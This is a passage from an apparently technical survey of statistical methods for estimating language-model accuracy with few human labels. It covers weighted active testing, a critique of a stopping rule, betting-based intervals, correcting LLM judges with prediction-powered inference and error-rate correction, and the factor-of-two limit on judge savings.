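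Wrong labels caused the clearest failure. With the 70-billion-parameter surrogate, active testing did badly on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Berrada and colleagues found that 67% of the 136 sentences on which the tested model had the highest losses were mislabelled. The estimate improved once they removed these sentences. A strong surrogate gives such items a low chance of selection because it predicts that the tested model will be right, so any wrong label that is sampled gets a large weight. An evaluator who has to buy labels can't remove the wrong ones in advance, but can have graders recheck any label with an unusually large effect on the estimate.

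Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested whether subtracting a prediction helps in practice. They used 500 labels and 1,000 repeated trials on each of four tables of numerical data and two sets of images. On both image sets, LURE had a larger median error than random sampling, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. With a prediction subtracted first, the errors were lower than for random sampling on all six datasets, except in one setting, which subtracted the full prediction and only matched random sampling. Subtracting half of the prediction is safer when the predictions are only moderately related to the true losses.

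They also prove that the coverage of normal-approximation intervals for these estimates, including LURE, approaches the stated level as the number of labels grows, provided that the selection probabilities have a lower bound. Berrada and colleagues had estimated LURE's error by resampling the weighted losses from a single run. Resampling was a useful check in their experiments, but it has no such proof because the draws depend on one another.

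The best direct evidence on accuracy comes from software engineering, where estimating a program's reliability on the inputs it receives in use is called operational testing. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, compared seven sampling methods on DistilBERT, a small language model, using three sets of film reviews. All the methods except simple random sampling chose items using an auxiliary variable, either the model's confidence or the entropy of its predictions (a measure of their uncertainty).

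Simple random sampling was among the most precise methods for estimating accuracy, but unequal selection found far more wrong answers. With 200 labels from 50,000 reviews, random sampling found about 22 wrong answers on average, while a method that favoured low-confidence items found about 79. The best way to choose items therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants a precise score or examples of mistakes to fix.

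### A comparison of selection strategies

Purificato and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing eight selection strategies on 18 language datasets. Most of the datasets are for text classification, and the rest are for tagging words or writing summaries. The strategies include picking the items on which a surrogate is most uncertain, spreading the labels widely over the pool, and picking items on which the parts of a small attention network disagree. The team used four ways of turning texts into embeddings, evaluated several models, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

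No strategy was always best, and the differences from random sampling were small. The study's own disagreement strategy tended to do slightly better with few labels. Results from the more elaborate strategies also depended more on the choice of embedding and tested model, while random sampling gave similar results across these choices. As in the DistilBERT study, selection was more useful for finding particular items. With 100 labels on a set of medical abstracts, the disagreement strategy's score for finding the rarest class was more than twice that of random sampling.

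In the paper's main result, the strategies need up to 95% fewer labels than the full test set and estimate accuracy to within 1 point of the full set's. This is weak evidence for the strategies, because it compares them with labelling everything rather than with random sampling. One of the tested models is 96% accurate on the 25,000 film reviews in IMDB, and a simple random sample of about 365 reviews (1.5% of the set) estimates that accuracy with a typical error of 1 point.

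The strategies in the experiments also add the highest-scoring items to the sample, with no random draw. Each item's chance of selection is either 1 or 0, and no weights can remove the resulting bias. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well random selection with suitable weights and predictions would do. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making the selection random by turning such scores into probabilities, or by picking a random item some of the time.

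### Does LURE overstate accuracy?

Purificato and colleagues decided against PURE and LURE because, according to a calculation in their appendix, both overstate accuracy. For a model that gets every item right in a pool of 500, with 450 items labelled, PURE gives an accuracy of 189.8% and LURE 172.4%.

The calculation uses a selection chance of $1/N = 1/500$ for every draw, which is correct only for the first. When items are drawn uniformly without replacement, each remaining item has a chance of $1/(N-m+1)$ on draw $m$, which rises to 1/51 by the last draw. If each of the 51 items left at that point had a chance of 1/500, the chances would add up to about 10% instead of 100%. With the correct chances, every LURE weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly 100%. PURE's weights fall from 1.898 for the first label to 0.102 for the last, but they average 1, so it also gives 100%.

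Their estimator instead divides each result by $Nq$, where $q$ is the item's chance of being picked next. This is the simple formula for draws with replacement, and Farquhar and colleagues had already pointed out that it is biased when items are drawn without replacement. In the same example, its weights fall from 1 to 0.102 and average 0.551, so a perfect model would score 55.1%.

LURE is correct on average, but as Purificato and colleagues point out, a weighted estimate can exceed 100% when the selection chances are unequal, because it varies from sample to sample. Reporting 100% whenever the estimate is higher always brings it closer to the true accuracy, but makes the average estimate slightly too low. Using LURE to estimate the error rate instead also solves the problem for a perfect model, which has no wrong answers to weight, so its estimated accuracy is exactly 100% in every sample.

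## Stopping when two estimates agree

An evaluator who picks items with unequal probabilities can use the same labels to compute a plain average, which is biased, and a weighted average, which corrects for those probabilities. Purificato and colleagues, who ran the comparison of selection strategies above, propose to stop labelling when the two averages agree. They propose this because active testing normally uses up a budget fixed in advance, even when fewer labels would be enough.

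### The rule and its reported results

After each label, the evaluator computes both averages on the $n$ items labelled so far, and stops as soon as

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}z_i-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\frac{z_i}{Nq_i}\right| < \tau ,$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that item $i$ had of being the next one picked. The reasoning is that the plain average is biased while the strategy has explored only part of the pool, and that this bias fades as it explores more. Once the gap is below $\tau$, Purificato and colleagues consider the estimate stable and expect further labels to change it very little.

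They report stopping points for two datasets, with $\tau = 0.01$ and a budget of 1,000 labels. IMDB contains 25,000 film reviews, and the tested model classifies 96.2% of them correctly. QNLI contains 5,463 question-sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the sentence answers the question. Its accuracy on QNLI is 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

| Strategy | Labels at the stop, IMDB | Labels at the stop, QNLI |
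|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an attention network (their own) | 50 | 100 |
| Uncertainty of a surrogate | 200 | 400 |
| Random sampling | 100 | never stops |
| Random sampling in fixed class proportions | 250 | not given |

At two cents a label, the paper's own strategy costs $1 on IMDB and $2 on QNLI. The paper compares these costs with $110 for labelling all of IMDB and $500 for all of QNLI, but the figures seem to be swapped, since IMDB's 25,000 labels would cost $500 and QNLI's 5,463 about $109. The 50-fold saving it reports for 500 labels on QNLI should therefore be about 11-fold.

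The stopping results don't show how close the estimates came to the accuracy on the full dataset. Because the full labels would be unavailable in practice, Purificato and colleagues redefine "estimation error" for these runs as the gap between the two averages. By that definition, the error is below $\tau$ at every stop, however wrong the estimate is.

### What a small gap measures

The gap can also be written as a single sum:

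$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}z_i\left(1-\frac1{Nq_i}\right)\right| .$$

A wrong answer contributes nothing to the gap between the two estimates, and a right answer contributes 1 minus its weight. If all the weights are close to 1, the gap is small regardless of the model's accuracy or how unrepresentative the sample is. The evaluator knows each item's chance of selection, so they could check how close the weights are to 1 without labelling anything.

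The rule as printed has no minimum sample size. If the first answer is wrong, both averages are 0, and labelling stops with an estimated accuracy of 0%. Under uniform random sampling, the first item's weight is 1, so if the first answer is right, both averages are 1 and labelling stops with an estimate of 100%. On QNLI, about half of all evaluations with random sampling would report 0% and the other half 100%.

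Requiring a minimum sample would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the gap between the two averages more informative. Under uniform sampling, the LURE weights of Farquhar and colleagues are all 1, so the gap would be zero at every sample size. With the simpler weights used here, the gap is about 0.1 points after 50 IMDB reviews. It grows as labelling continues, because these weights are biased for draws without replacement, and would reach about 48 points with all 25,000 reviews labelled.

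With unequal selection, the rule can also pick bad samples. In the earlier example, where the evaluator picks hard items three times as often as easy ones, the plain average tends towards 65% and the weighted average towards the true 75%. The gap therefore settles at 10 points. This is the bias of the plain average, which the evaluator wasn't going to report. Labelling stops only if the two averages agree by chance. If the evaluator checks after every label, 35% of evaluations stop at the first label and report 0%, and about three quarters eventually stop.

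If the evaluator checks only after every 50 labels, up to 1,000, about 8% of evaluations stop early. The weighted average is unbiased at a fixed sample size, but in the evaluations that stop early it averages about 64%, which is 11 points too low. The two averages agree when the sample happens to contain too few right answers from the easy half, because those answers have the largest weights.

A large gap is more useful, since it warns the evaluator that unequal selection has distorted the plain average.

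Importance sampling, which uses the same kind of weights in computer simulations, has similar problems. Practitioners often stop when the variance estimated from the weighted sample falls below a threshold. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this test will very probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the threshold, even if an accurate estimate requires far more draws. They conclude that a small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) adds that a sample full of moderate weights can make the estimated variance look reliable even when the sampling distribution was a poor choice.

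The gap between the two estimates is an even weaker signal than the estimated variance, which at least depends on how much the results vary. With 48 of 50 answers right and equal weights, the gap is zero but the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. Berrada and colleagues' resampling method would also give about 2.8 points.

### Why did random sampling not stop first?

If the gap depends on how even the weights are, random sampling should stop before any other strategy. In the reported results, random sampling takes 100 labels to stop on IMDB and never stops on QNLI, so the experiments must have differed from the printed algorithm.

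All the reported stops are multiples of 50, which suggests that the experiments applied the rule once per batch of 50 labels. The stop at 50 labels on IMDB would then be the earliest possible. But checking in batches can't explain the results for random sampling, because its gap after 50 labels should be only about 0.1 points on IMDB and 0.2 on QNLI.

The results are easier to explain if the experiments compared each estimate with the accuracy on the full dataset and averaged this error over the ten random seeds. For random samples from IMDB, the average error falls below 1 point at about 230 labels, so with checks every 50 labels, sampling would stop at 250. Sampling in fixed class proportions did stop there. On QNLI, the average error is still 1.1 points after 1,000 labels, so random sampling would usually not stop within the budget. Random sampling on IMDB stopped at 100 labels, which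 is early under this explanation, though with ten seeds it could be chance.

This is only a guess, and it contradicts the paper's own description of the rule. If it is right, finding the stopping points required labels for the whole dataset, so an evaluator without those labels couldn't use the rule.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement strategy's early stops is that its scores hardly distinguish one review from another. This assumes that its selection chances are proportional to its scores, as in the paper's formula for uncertainty sampling. The strategy always takes the highest-scoring reviews, so their weights are below 1. For a model with 96% accuracy, a gap of less than 1 point between the two estimates then means that the top 50 reviews score only about 1% above the average review.

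### The finite-sample bound

Purificato and colleagues support the rule with two propositions. The first is that the gap goes to zero as the labelled sample grows to cover the whole pool, which doesn't help an evaluator who has labelled 50 of 25,000 items. In the proof, $q_i$ is also different from the $q_i$ in the stopping rule. It is the probability that item $i$ is in the sample, which rises to 1 as the sample grows.

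The second proposition is an upper bound on the expected gap after $n$ labels. Write $\hat\theta$ for the plain average and $\hat\theta_w$ for the weighted one. The proof starts from the triangle inequality,

$$|\hat\theta-\hat\theta_w| \le |\hat\theta-\theta|+|\hat\theta_w-\theta| ,$$

so two averages that are both close to the pool accuracy must be close to each other. A stopping rule needs the converse, which is false, because two averages can be equal and both be 10 points off. Even a perfect bound on the gap would therefore say nothing about the error.

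For uniform sampling, the bound comes to

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt2\,n^{1.5}} .$$

For a pool of $N=25{,}000$ and $n=50$ labels, the bound is 50, or 5,000 percentage points, although the two averages are identical with the weights used in this proof. The bound falls below 1 only after about 680 labels and reaches the threshold of 0.01 at about 14,600 labels, more than half of the pool.

The proof also contains mistakes. One step claims that the average error of $\hat\theta$ is no larger than its bias:

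$$\mathbb{E}|\hat\theta-\theta| \le |\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]-\theta| .$$

The inequality in this step is the reverse of what Jensen's inequality gives. Under uniform sampling the bias is zero, so the step would imply that a single random label gives the pool accuracy exactly. Another step applies Hoeffding's bound to the weighted average but scales the weights incorrectly. With the correct scale, the bound for the 50 labels above is 0.18, whereas the paper's formula gives 50.

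For uncertainty sampling, where item $i$ has a score $u_i$ and a selection chance proportional to it, the bound includes the term

$$\frac{\sqrt{N\sum_i u_i^2}}{\sum_i u_i}\,\sigma ,$$

with $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the results in the pool. This term doesn't depend on $n$, and Purificato and colleagues themselves call it an irreducible bias when the sample is a small part of the pool. In the example with the easy and hard halves, it is 48 points, compared with a true limit of 10. So the paper's own theory gives no reason to expect the gap to fade within a budget of 1,000 labels.

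### How much 50 labels can establish

The disagreement strategy doesn't draw its items at random, so the following random-sampling intervals don't apply to its samples. If the 50 IMDB reviews had been a random sample with 48 right answers, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 86.5% to 98.9%. For 51 right answers out of 100 on QNLI, it would run from 41.3% to 60.6%. To estimate pool accuracy to within ±1 point with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 1,330 random labels on IMDB and 3,480 on QNLI. The full budget of 1,000 would give ±1.2 points on IMDB and ±2.8 on QNLI.

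An estimate from 50 labels can still be close to the true accuracy. At 96.2% accuracy, a random sample of 50 is typically off by only 2.7 points. About 28% of such samples contain exactly 48 right answers, which puts the estimate within 0.2 points of the full-set accuracy. On QNLI, the model's answers are close to guesses, so its mistakes may have little to do with an item's score. If so, choosing the highest-scoring items would cause little bias.

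Purificato and colleagues report stopping results for only these two of the 18 datasets and say the others are consistent. A harder test would use a model with, say, 80% accuracy that makes most of its mistakes on texts the strategy tends to select. The sample would then contain too many wrong answers, but the gap between the averages could still be small.

### A safer stopping rule

A safer rule would stop when a valid interval is narrow enough. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives such an interval for auditors, who have to check a company's transactions by hand and may have an AI system's guesses about which are misstated. The auditor samples transactions with unequal probabilities and without repeats, and stops when the interval reaches the target width.

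The method extends the betting games described earlier. For pool accuracy, the capital against a candidate $m$ changes at draw $t$ by the factor

$$1+\lambda_t\left(\frac{z_{i_t}}{Nq_t}-\Big(m-\frac1N\sum_{s<t}z_{i_s}\Big)\right) ,$$

where $q_t$ is the chance with which the evaluator picked item $i_t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the bet. The inner bracket is the number of right answers that must remain among the unlabelled items if $m$ is true, divided by $N$. It is also the expected value of the weighted result, so the game is fair for the true accuracy. The selection chances can depend on all earlier labels, as long as every remaining item has some chance. As before, the evaluator keeps the candidates whose capital is below $20, which gives at least 95% coverage at all labels together.

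This guarantee takes many more labels than the agreement rule. With uniform selection, the closed-form betting interval for 48 right answers out of 50 runs from 79.8% to 99.9%. At 96% accuracy, reaching ±3 points takes about 600 labels, and reaching ±1 takes roughly 4,800 from a pool of 25,000. Good predictions can reduce the number of labels needed. Shekhar and colleagues use predictions to choose items and to narrow the interval, and their method stops using those that turn out to be unrelated to the results.

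A betting interval is valid from the first label. A normal approximation requires a minimum sample with perhaps ten wrong answers, which takes about 260 random labels at IMDB's accuracy. If the weights are unequal, it also helps to check that no single weight dominates. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest continuing until the largest weight is expected to make up less than about 1% of the total, which takes more than 100 labels when the weights are equal. They also give an example in which this check passes too early, so it can only supplement an interval.

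Whatever triggers the stop, the evaluator should test the whole procedure on datasets that are already fully labelled. Ling and colleagues likewise argue that validation has to test the stated decision rule itself. Each run should make fresh random draws, stop by the rule and compute the final interval. The evaluator then counts how often the interval contains the model's accuracy on the full pool. Ten runs are far too few, because a procedure with only 80% coverage has an 11% chance of no misses in ten runs. With 2,000 runs, the standard error of a measured coverage near 95% is about half a percentage point.

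A strategy that always takes the highest-scoring items may pick nearly the same items in every run, so it has to be made random for this test to be useful. The test should also include runs in which the budget runs out before the interval is narrow enough. In such cases, Ling and colleagues advise evaluators to continue testing, draw no conclusion or ask for human review.

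## Using an automatic judge together with a few human labels

An automatic judge can grade every answer in the pool for a small fraction of the price of human labels. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 answers, which would cost $50,000 to grade at $5 per human judgement and at most $100 with a judge that costs a cent or less per call. When the standard is an expert's verdict, human labels for a small random sample can correct the judge's scores, and the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human labels alone.

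### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose that the judge accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and rejects a share $r$ of the wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is $\theta$, the share of answers that the judge accepts is

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-r)(1-\theta) .$$

If a model's accuracy is 80% and the judge is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the judge will mark about 74% of answers correct (72% that are correct and 2% that are not). After 10,000 verdicts, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 73.1% to 74.9%. Grading a million answers would narrow the interval, but it would still centre on about 74% rather than the true 80%.

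Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. For the judge in the example, wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel only when the model's accuracy is 50%. For a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, they cancel at 75%. When Lee and colleagues simulated this second judge with 1,000 verdicts, the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the model's true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy.

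An automatic judge can also rank models in the wrong order, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and the tested models correctly answer every question the judge does. A model then loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

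### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few true labels with many predictions, without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. Let $g_j$ be 1 if the judge accepts answer $j$ and 0 if it rejects it. The estimate is the judge's average over the whole pool plus the average difference between human and judge on the $n$ labelled items:

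$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N g_j + \frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(z_i-g_i) .$$

This is the earlier formula for subtracting a prediction, with the judge's verdict as the prediction and every item equally likely to be selected, so it is unbiased if the labelled items are a uniform random sample. The small surrogate models in *CELEUS* can replace the judge.

Suppose the judge accepts 7,400 of the 10,000 answers in a pool (74.0%). In a sample of 300 answers from the pool, human graders accept 247 (82.3%) and the judge accepts 227 (75.7%), a difference of 6.7 percentage points. Adding this difference to the judge's 74.0% gives an estimate of about 80.7%. The estimate is lower than the human average because the judge accepted a larger share of the sample than of the pool, which suggests that right answers are overrepresented in the sample.

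### How much the judge's verdicts are worth

The estimate can also rely on the judge to a greater or lesser degree. With a weight $\lambda$, it becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar z_S + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{pool}}-\bar g_S) ,$$

where $\bar z_S$ and $\bar g_S$ are the human and judge averages on the labelled items. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out.

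In a large pool, $\bar g_{\text{pool}}$ adds almost no error, and the variance is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathrm{Var}(z)-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)\Big) .$$

This is a quadratic in $\lambda$, with its minimum at $\lambda^*=\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)/\mathrm{Var}(g)$. Substituting this weight gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2), \qquad \rho^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(z)\,\mathrm{Var}(g)} ,$$

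where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge results. The number of labels needed for a given precision therefore shrinks by the factor $1-\rho^2$.

In the example with 80% accuracy, $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and $\mathrm{Var}(g)$ is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. The covariance is $\theta(s-p)$ = 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.74) = 0.128. This gives a best weight of 0.67 and a $\rho^2$ of 0.53, so the evaluator needs 53% fewer labels. With a weight of 1, the reduction would be only 40%.

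These figures apply to pool accuracy, or to population accuracy when the number of verdicts is very large. For population accuracy with 300 labels, 10,000 verdicts reduce the variance by 52%, but 1,000 verdicts reduce it by only 37%, because the judge's average over 1,000 verdicts has a noticeable error of its own.

The evaluator usually has to estimate the best weight from the same labels, which adds some error. For normally distributed results, using an estimated weight helps only if $\rho^2$ is above $1/(n-2)$. This threshold is about 0.06 with 20 labels and a negligible 0.003 with 300.

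A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the human graders on 82% of the answers, and its acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but $\rho$ is zero, so its verdicts save no labels. The evaluator doesn't know that the two rates match, and finding out takes as many labels as measuring accuracy directly.

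### Correcting by the judge's error rates

Lee and colleagues recommend a different correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical screening tests in 1978. The evaluator uses the labelled answers to estimate $s$ and $r$, then solves the equation for the judge's acceptance rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p+\hat r-1}{\hat s+\hat r-1} .$$

In the example, this gives (0.74 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 80%. The interval has to allow for errors in all three estimates. With $M$ judge verdicts, $n_1$ labelled right answers and $n_0$ labelled wrong ones, the variance is approximately

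$$\frac{1}{(s+r-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{M}+\frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 r(1-r)}{n_0}\right].$$

Only the first term of the variance shrinks as the judge grades more answers. With 10,000 verdicts and 300 labels, the first term alone would give a half-width of 1.1 points, while all three give 4.4 points. An evaluator who treats the estimated rates as exact reports an interval about a quarter as wide as it should be. Lee and colleagues used the full variance and a small adjustment for few labels. In simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, their intervals had close to 95% coverage at every accuracy.

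The denominator $s+r-1$, known as Youden's index, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.8 in the example. A judge that is right 70% of the time has an index of only 0.4, which doubles the effect of every error in the estimated rates. These are the 95% half-widths for a model with 80% accuracy, 300 random labels and a very large number of verdicts:

| Method | Judge right 90% of the time (points) | Judge right 70% of the time (points) |
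|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Correction by error rates | 4.2 | 13.0 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds in general. For large samples, error-rate correction has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference with weight 1, unless the judge is perfect. For right-or-wrong labels, prediction-powered inference with the best weight has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach.

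Their variance formulas also lead to a simple comparison. With random labels and unlimited verdicts, $n$ labels are worth this many labels without a judge:

$$\text{error-rate correction: } \frac{n\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{prediction-powered, best weight: } \frac{n}{1-\rho^2} .$$

With the 90% judge, 300 human labels are as informative as 341 labels used alone under error-rate correction, and 641 under prediction-powered inference. The difference is always $n$, the number of human labels, because error-rate correction uses them only to learn about the judge and ignores what they show directly about the model's accuracy. Error-rate correction therefore beats using the human labels alone only if $\rho^2$ is above one half.

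Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used human labels for 10% of the comparisons and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 for the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the best weight, 35 to 44 points with weight 1, and 76 to 96 points with error-rate correction. Ordinary intervals from the same 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide, so adding the judges' verdicts did not visibly narrow the intervals. The judges' Youden's indices were only 0.14 to 0.46.

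### Reusing labels from another model

Lee and colleagues prefer error-rate correction because it can stay unbiased when the labelled answers come from a different source than the judged ones. Suppose the example's labels come from an older model with 60% accuracy. The judge accepts 58% of that model's answers, so prediction-powered inference with weight 1 adds 2 points to the new model's 74% acceptance rate and gives an estimate of 76%. If $s$ and $r$ are the same for both models, error-rate correction gives the right answer, 80%.

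The judge's error rates often differ between models. Suppose the new model's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge rejects only 70% of them instead of 90%. It then accepts 78% of the new model's answers, and correcting this score with the old rates gives 85%. The true accuracy is 80%, so the corrected score is 5 points too high, while the uncorrected score is only 2 points too low.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such differences on MMLU-Pro. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its Youden's index was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In the biology comparison, a correction that used the same rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher, and its interval excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting the index separately for each model, but this requires labels for each model's answers, so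 reuse saves less labelling. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the new model's answers should use prediction-powered inference instead.

Other researchers have extended the error-rate approach. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, and includes a version for judges whose reliability varies between groups of outputs. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use imperfect judges to certify that a failure rate is below a safety threshold. Correcting for the judge's errors is especially important when failures are rare. If a model fails 0.5% of the time, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers will report a failure rate of about 2.4%.

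### The factor-of-two limit

Evaluators most want help with new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a model is better than the judge, the judge can replace at most half of the human labels, however many answers it grades.

The first step of the proof shows that no unbiased estimator based on $n$ random labels and any number of verdicts has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Using a judge with $n$ labels therefore gives at most the precision of $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without a judge. The second step shows that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human graders on at least 50% of the answers, but no more often than the tested model is right.

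This condition is stricter than it may seem, because a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the human graders exactly as often as the model is right. A judge that meets the condition therefore makes at least as many mistakes as one that accepts everything, and is informative only because its mistakes are different. It has to catch nearly all the wrong answers to come close to the limit. For example, if a model is 95% accurate and the judge rejects all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.47.

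The limit depends on several other assumptions:

- Results and verdicts are both right-or-wrong. For judges that give a probability instead, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- The human labels are a uniform random sample. Dividing the pool into groups can help if the judge is better than the model in some of them.
- The estimator uses only the labels and verdicts, and nothing else about the items.
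- The estimator has to be unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are. Knowing the rates from earlier work would remove the limit, but they would have to apply to the new model.

If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. In the main example, the judge is wrong on 10% of the answers and the model on 20%, but adding the judge is only as useful as having 2.1 times as many human labels. A judge can be more accurate than the model it grades if checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

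In tests on MMLU and on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often far below two, especially on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts always helped, and with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5% less accurate.

Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with this. Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on chatbot comparisons and found that error-rate correction would not beat human labels alone for any of them. By the formula above, $\rho^2$ was below one half for all seven, so prediction-powered inference would have saved less than half the labels. The strongest judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, were closest to the point where error-rate correction would help. On AlpacaEval, which Lee and colleagues treat as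 an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was already past that point.

### Confidence and judges in an October 2026 study

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies two uses for the same human labels. The evaluator can group answers by the tested model's stated confidence and label them directly, or use the labels to measure a judge's error rates.

For the first use, they simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which is right on 80.5% of their MMLU-Pro questions. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when each confidence group got labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional grouping needs roughly a fifth fewer labels to reach the same error. Proportional grouping can work even if the confidence scores are inaccurate.

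For the second use, each of eight models judged the other seven, giving 56 pairs per benchmark. Error-rate correction needed fewer human labels than random sampling for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but each human label used to correct its judgements was worth only a quarter of a label used in random sampling. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, with each label worth 1.45 randomly sampled ones.

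These counts understate how useful judges are, because the study doesn't test prediction-powered inference. That method adds at most one ordinary label to each of these values, so a label would be worth up to 1.25 ordinary labels with Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 2.45 in the best pair. Most of the other pairs would probably save some labels too. But at most 6 of the 112 pairs could save more than half the labels, which supports the factor-of-two limit as a rule of thumb for recent models. For GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts could save at most about 20% of the labels, roughly what grouping by the model's own confidence saves without a judge.

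Choi and colleagues also calculate how much a human label must cost before using the judge saves money. For the six favourable pairs, this break-even price ranges from $0.09 to $21.55 per label, at API prices from October 2026. The break-even price depends heavily on the correction method. For the judge in the main example, the same calculation gives a price equal to about 480 judge calls per label with error-rate correction, but only about 5 with prediction-powered inference. Both figures assume that the tested model's answers already exist.

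### A finite-sample method with a fallback

The intervals so far rely on the normal approximation. A simple finite-sample bound, such as Hoeffding's, can cancel the judge's benefit. The difference between the human label and the judge's, $z-g$, lies between −1 and 1, which is twice the range of $z$ alone. Hoeffding's half-width therefore doubles, and the same precision takes four times as many labels.

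Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) propose R-AutoEval+ in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*. R-AutoEval+ has a reliability guarantee that holds for the number of labels actually used. It adjusts how much it relies on the judge, using a fixed list of possible weights, and uses only human labels if the judge is too inaccurate. The researchers prove that it needs no more labels than a method without a judge, and confirm both properties in experiments on choosing prompts and compressed versions of language models.

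The proof about the number of labels applies only when the required reliability is high enough. The betting games described earlier suggest why. Suppose five players share the starting dollar equally. One bets using only the human labels, and the other four also use the judge, each with a different weight. If the judge is good, the players who use it soon hold most of the capital. If it is useless, the first player has to turn 20 cents into $20, a hundredfold gain instead of a twentyfold one, which takes roughly 50% more labels. If the allowed error probability is one in a million instead of 5%, the same split requires only about 12% more labels.

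### Dividing repeated calls among answers

A judge may give the same answer different scores on different calls. Saha and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of calls among many answers to minimize the largest error in any answer's mean score. If the scores for answer $i$ have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the mean of $n_i$ calls has variance $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, so the best number of calls is proportional to $\sigma_i^2$. Their method first scores every answer a few times to estimate the variances, then gives each further call to the answer whose mean is most uncertain. With $B$ calls in total, the largest error is at most about $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2/B}$, apart from logarithmic factors. In their experiments, the method needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same largest error. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*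 (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. If the goal is instead to estimate the average score over a pool of answers, the number of calls should be proportional to $\sigma_i$, by Neyman's rule. Repeated calls reduce only the random variation in the judge's scores, so the evaluator still needs human labels to correct the judge's systematic errors.

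## Using the records of earlier models

An evaluator can use the results of earlier models on the same questions to predict how a new model will do before it answers anything. This can save calls to the model as well as labels, whereas an automatic judge can only grade answers the model has already given. But the predictions tend to be wrong when the new model is better than the earlier ones, so the evaluator needs a way to correct them.

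### Item response theory and factor models

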